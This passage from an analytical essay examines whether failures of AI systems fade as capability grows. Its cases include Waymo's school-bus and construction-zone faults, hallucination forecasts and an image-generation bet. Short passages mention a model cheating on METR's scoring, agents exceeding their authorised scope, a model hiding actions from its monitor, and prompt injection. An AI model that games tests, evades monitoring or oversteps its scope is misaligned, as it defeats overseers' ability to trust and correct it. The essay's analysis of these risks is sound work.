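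Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall it announced in December required no further repairs because the cars already had the new software. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

But Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses. Government Technology reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by the time it wrote to NHTSA, including five after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars might not have received the fix yet, since Waymo was still installing it, but that can't explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

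One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, says in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), that the car correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. Its software then prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the earlier prediction error could not have prevented this. To a parent or a police officer, passing a stopped school bus is a single failure, but it can have several causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

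In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. That sounds as if the repair achieved nothing, but the exposure was very different. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair lasted almost a year, and the company was driving about twice as many miles a week for much of it. Cars may have covered roughly ten times the distance after the repair. If the violation rate per mile had fallen by 80%, there would still have been twice as many violations afterwards. (Encounters with school buses would be a better measure than miles, especially as schools close for the summer.)

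Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing vehicles, and a violation involving a bus without them might go unrecorded.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Such a pause would have reduced exposure even if no one had found the remaining causes.

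### Lower risk without the end of a failure

The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it didn't affect Waymo's impressive crash record. Human drivers don't reliably stop for school buses either, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. A robotaxi could therefore be safer than the average driver overall, and perhaps even around school buses, and still fail in a way that a school district considers unacceptable.

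The crash comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways, where Waymo has had a recurring problem with construction zones. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo had suspended freeway driving in May to work on the problem. In November, after it had made changes and resumed freeway driving, three of its cars entered another closed zone near San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state then banned the cars from freeways until the company could show that it had corrected the problem.

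Waymo didn't carry passengers on freeways until 2025, so before then they faced no risk of riding into a closed freeway construction zone. The company's progress made this failure possible by giving its cars access to a new kind of road.

### Failures that come with new abilities

Some failures of language models also require a certain level of skill. One is cheating, which means getting credit for a task without doing the work as intended. In June 2026, METR reported that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

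Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks that each take a skilled person ten hours, but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if testers count the cheats as successes, 45% if they count them as failures, and 53% (45 of 85) if they drop those 15 tasks. The model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below ten hours if cheats count as failures and above ten hours otherwise.

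A weak model may never cheat in this way because it can't find the scoring program or work out how to exploit it. A forecaster with records only from weak models would therefore have no reason to expect the problem, let alone predict when it would go away.

An agent can also exceed its authority. If asked to tidy one folder, it might delete files in another. A chatbot that only writes text can't do that, however poor its judgement. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which covered deception and whether the model stayed within its authorised scope. The decision kept that version's failures from reaching the public. But because companies may hold back their worst-behaved models, failure rates measured only in released products can make the latest models look better behaved than they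 are.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's new abilities. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said that it may never be possible to fully prevent attacks that hide hostile instructions in content such as web pages.

### Can better AI find and repair the failures?

More capable AI can also help people find failures. Topaz's team audited 97.1 million references, too many to check by hand, and used AI to help separate fabricated references from real ones with minor formatting differences.

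Repairs can be fast too. Thirty-eight days after the first known incident, Waymo decided to release its school-bus fix, and 18 days later it had updated every affected car. Nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can also update it for all its users at once, but it can't update copies that people have downloaded.

AI companies also hope to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If they succeed, they could study many more failures and test many more fixes than human researchers can. This is probably the best reason to expect failures that have grown with capability to stop growing.

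However, finding a failure doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Almost all the papers that Topaz's team flagged for fake references remain uncorrected, even though correcting a reference is much easier than retraining a model. Waymo had strong reasons to keep its cars from passing school buses, but the cars continued to do so after the first repair.

Cheating and deception are harder to deal with because a model may get better at avoiding detection. A fake reference doesn't become harder to look up when the model improves, but an agent that knows how its monitor works might learn to hide what it is doing. If detected cases then fell, researchers would need an independent check to tell whether the agent was cheating less or hiding it better. For example, they could plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches.

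## How past forecasts about AI failures turned out

People have been predicting the end of hallucination since at least 2023, and several of their deadlines have passed. Others predicted that hallucination, or some other failure, would never go away. Both groups can claim to be partly right, mainly because few of them said exactly what would count as eliminating a failure.

### Forecasts of a cure

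In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an audience in Delhi that he thought the hallucination problem would get to "a much, much better place". O'Brien reports that he expected this to take "a year and a half, two years", after which "we won't still talk about these". The two years ended in June 2025.

The first part of this forecast did better than the second. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, two questions about OpenAI's progress opened the same month. *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) set a low bar, which OpenAI met on 13 May 2024, six months earlier than the forecasters expected. *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (Metaculus, 2023) asked whether OpenAI would cut GPT-4's original rate of hallucination by about 80% by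 30 June 2025. The answer was no. People were still discussing the problem on 4 June 2025, when *Why AI is still making things up* (Axios, 2025) was the lead item in a newsletter.

Others gave shorter deadlines. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet him any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months, but declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. In April 2024, a former Google researcher predicted that hallucinations would be solvable within a year (Fortune, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, 2024). "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", since a laboratory could know how to fix a failure long before its customers had the fix. But nearly two years later, the best system on the HalluHard test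 still hallucinated in about 30% of cases.

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, forecast in 2023 that hallucination would be nearly gone by 2025. He was more cautious by the time he headed Microsoft AI. In *Agents of action*, he expected "enormous progress in reducing hallucinations" in 2025 but called the problem "still a critical blocker". He also said that AI would need two more model generations to work consistently, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but nobody can score that forecast without a definition of "consistently". A count of generations is also a poor substitute for a date, because a company chooses which model to call GPT-6.

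In November 2024, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said a solution to AI hallucination was several years off, as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports. In early 2026 he told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* allows that he may have meant AI hallucinates "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable".

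Even that claim is too strong for some products. In August 2026, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported that AI-written news timelines on Polymarket, a betting website, misrepresented real news stories and cited others that didn't exist (CJR, *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*).

### Scott Alexander's bet

A forecast about image generators has a much clearer record. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a description but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The ability to combine parts in the right relation is called compositionality. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research".

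A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI with general human intelligence. The two bet $100. On 1 June 2025, they would ask the best available image generator for five scenes:

- A stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth.
- An oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
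- A child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
- An astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
- A pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

The generator would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one picture was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Because some generators refused to draw people, the pictures could show robots instead.

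Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, llama and basketball scenes correctly, though he admitted to being lenient about the farmer, which was a robot in a little hat. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff judge the same pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

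| Date | Image generator | Scenes right, out of five | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Forecasters expected an earlier win in Scott Alexander's bet on image models. The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had a 90% community forecast that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023, but none did. Judges also continued to disagree. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, though possibly for different pictures from the ones Alexander scored.

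Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. A stricter judge might have rejected it, but Alexander would still have won the bet with four correct scenes.

He won the bet, which had a three-year deadline, but his original forecast was wrong. He had expected the problems to fade in a few months, and even by his own scoring they took about two and a half years.

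The rules also allowed a very unreliable system to win. If a generator draws a scene correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

If each picture has a 10% chance of being correct and the attempts are independent, the generator has a 65% chance of drawing a given scene correctly at least once in ten attempts. If all five scenes are equally hard, it then has a 77% chance of getting three or more of them, so it would probably have met the bet's terms. If each picture has a 20% chance of being correct, that chance rises to 99%. The bet tested whether a system could draw these scenes at all, and someone who needed a correct picture every time would have wanted a different test.

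A fixed test let the two sides agree on who had won, but it didn't settle what the win meant. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen expected Alexander to win by 2025 but questioned how well the bet measured image understanding. GPT-4o still made mistakes when Alexander gave it a more complicated scene, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline.

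In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times.

Memorised prompts can't explain all of the improvement, though. Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene that wasn't in the bet. His results and Alexander's are fairly consistent. GPT-4o could combine more things than DALL-E 2 but still failed when there were too many.

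### Forecasts that a failure would persist

Marcus had argued since 2022 that critics should ask whether a general kind of error recurs rather than whether a particular prompt still causes it. This is reasonable, because a company can fix an example without fixing its cause. But it makes his forecasts hard to score unless he says how common the general error has to be for them to count as correct.

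One of Marcus's favourite examples was a horse riding an astronaut, which image generators tended to draw the other way round. In June 2025, he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed this test four times out of four. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rode an astronaut, who rode a pelican, which rode a bicycle. A single picture that somebody chose to post can't show how often the model succeeds, but it does show that AI could by then draw a horse riding an astronaut.

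The general weakness with compositionality has also shrunk. In his reply to Alexander, Marcus mentioned poor results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, some of which test compositionality. The best models now solve nearly all of them. He predicted that clear counterexamples would still be "easy to find at the end of 2027". He had found half a dozen in less than an hour with GPT-4o, so someone could test this prediction by searching for an hour.

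Marcus has been right more often about the near future. In *Review of past predictions*, he forecast that hallucinations, reasoning errors and unreliability would "continue to haunt generative AI" in 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct. He scored these forecasts himself, and "continue to haunt" doesn't specify how common the failures must be. A forecaster who predicts every year that some hallucinations will remain the next year will probably be right for a long time, even if hallucinations become very rare.

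Yann LeCun's best-known example was more specific. Everyone knows that when somebody pushes a table, an object sitting on it moves too, but in 2022 LeCun said that a model would not learn this from text. Chatbots trained mostly on text soon gave the right answer when asked about it. This refutes his claim about the example, but a single question can't settle his broader view that such models don't properly understand the physical world.

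Emily Bender's claim "This isn't fixable" had no deadline, so it can be proven wrong but never confirmed. The reason she gave O'Brien, a "mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases", limits the claim to particular uses. On that view, the same model might be good enough for brainstorming but not for medical advice.

Her most testable prediction was that the remaining errors would be harder for readers to notice, and it has held up well. On HalluHard's research questions, the errors that remained with web search mostly involved real sources that didn't support the claims, which a reader can notice only by reading the source. Her claim that models are right only "by chance" is much harder to defend, because a system with web search can answer about 95% of short factual questions correctly.

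Some failed "never" forecasts were about general abilities. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini used to think that a program trained to predict the next word couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, says he was wrong about this and asks other sceptics to commit in advance to a specific line that would change their minds if a model crossed it. (He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this.)

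### How far the verdict depends on "disappear"

The table shows how the main forecasts turned out under each sense of "disappear". Scoring the middle column takes some judgement because none of the forecasters stated a tolerance.

| Forecast | The old test no longer triggers the failure | The failure is rare enough in use | The failure can no longer occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Suleyman: hallucination mostly gone by 2025 | Partly right | Wrong for demanding uses | Wrong |
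| Huang: models no longer hallucinate | Partly right | Wrong for demanding uses | Wrong |
| Alexander: image errors gone in a few months | Right, but years late | Unknown | Wrong |
| LeCun: text-trained models won't learn that the object moves with the table | Wrong | Probably wrong | Not refuted |
| Bender: hallucination isn't fixable | Partly wrong | Depends on the use | Right so far |
| Marcus: hallucination persists through 2025 | Partly wrong | Right for demanding uses | Right |

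Judging the forecasts by only the first or last column can make either group look foolish. Altman said only that people would stop talking about hallucinations, so judging him by the last column applies a standard he never set. The proofs that hallucination is inevitable also apply only to the last column, which matters least to most users. Measurements could change the verdict in the middle column, but the forecasts are vaguest there.

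Forecasts that an AI failure would disappear tended to get the date or the threshold wrong. Alexander's mainly needed a later date. Altman's would have needed a lower threshold, because people were still complaining about hallucinations more than a year after the later of his deadlines. The idea that "never" forecasts fail only on particular examples fits LeCun and partly fits Marcus, but it doesn't fit Carlini, who was wrong about what language models could do in general.

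The timing of the forecasts also favours the pessimists. A prediction that a failure will disappear within two years can be proved wrong after two years, while a prediction that it will never disappear can remain undecided for decades. A count of cases settled by 2026 will therefore include many failed short-term predictions that a problem would disappear, but no predictions that one will disappear by 2035. Predicting that a failure will last another year, as Marcus did, is also easier to get right than predicting that it will disappear completely.

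All of these forecasts are famous, which biases the sample further, as it did with the driverless-car forecasts. Journalists quote chief executives and outspoken critics, both of whom benefit from sounding confident. The sample leaves out private, moderate forecasts, such as a researcher's guess in 2023 that hallucination would fall by half in two years.

### What forecasting platforms recorded

Forecasting platforms avoid part of this problem because they record everyone's forecasts before the outcome is known. On the question about an 80% cut in hallucination, a copy of Metaculus from December 2024 shows a community forecast of 80%, six months before the question closed. The forecast had fallen to 10% by the close. Over the life of the question, the community scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. On the question with the lower bar, progress came sooner than forecasters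 expected. Like Altman's record, these results show real improvement but no cure, though two questions about one company are very little evidence.

Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, have also become more doubtful that hallucinations will be fixed. The market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025* stood at 8% in November 2025. In the version for the end of 2028, traders put the chance of a fix at 58% in November 2024 and 40% in February 2026, although models improved a great deal in between.

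Those prices are hard to interpret because the traders disagreed about what they were betting on. The creator of both markets first said he would resolve them No if he could copy somebody's prompt and get a hallucination. He later said a credible report of a 95% reduction would be enough for Yes. A system can meet both conditions. A fall in its hallucination rate from 40% of questions to 2% would be a 95% reduction, but somebody who asked it 100 questions would still have an 87% chance of seeing at least one hallucination.

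Traders also argued about whether web search should count, and the creator decided to judge the whole product, including any search tools. Marcus's forecasts for 2029 use a different standard. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists one as "Pure LLMs will still hallucinate", which could come true even if every chatbot people used had a reliable fact-checker attached.

Larger records exist for forecasts of AI capabilities, and they don't show a consistent bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which experts estimated when AI would reach certain milestones. The estimates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. In a tournament on AI progress, Metaculus forecasters only narrowly beat chance, according to Open Philanthropy. These results are a reason to put wide error bars on forecasts about AI failures too. But a milestone is reached as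 soon as one system succeeds, so the experts' record is a poor guide to when a failure will become rare across all systems.

### Rewriting a vague forecast

One of Carlini's forecasting questions about AI is whether the best systems will still "regularly" hallucinate. He carefully defines hallucination as making something up, such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist. But Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* defines "regularly" as often enough that "it matters", so the six traders who put the chance at 42% for January 2030 may not have had the same threshold in mind.

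A version that two people who disagree could both accept might look like this:

| Part of the forecast | Wording |
|---|---|
| Failure | A chatbot cites a paper, book or court decision that doesn't exist. A wrong page number or misspelled author doesn't count. |
| Test | Independent librarians check one randomly chosen citation from each of 10,000 answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote it. |
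| Population of uses | Answers to real requests for sources, from users who agreed to share them, on the three most widely used chatbots with their default settings. |
| Threshold | At most four of the 10,000 cited works don't exist, and the chatbots supply a citation for at least 90% of the requests. |
| Date | Users made the requests in December 2029, and the librarians publish their results by 31 March 2030. |

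The limit of four comes from a tolerance of 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the librarians would expect to find ten nonexistent works, and would find four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A pass would therefore be good evidence that the true rate was below the tolerance. But a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the tolerance, would still fail more often than not. Checking more citations would make that mistake less likely but would cost more.

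The requirement to answer 90% of requests stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to cite anything. Using real requests makes it harder to pass by training on a few famous prompts. Testing with default settings resolves the argument about web search, since most users will have whatever the company has switched on.

A forecaster should also give a probability. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 30%, they can compare their Brier scores once the outcome is known.

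The question doesn't count cases where the chatbot cites a real source that doesn't support its claim. A second forecast could cover these cases using the same answers, but the librarians would have to read each source, and the threshold would need to be different. The HalluHard results suggest that a forecaster should consider this second problem less likely than the first to be fixed by the same date.
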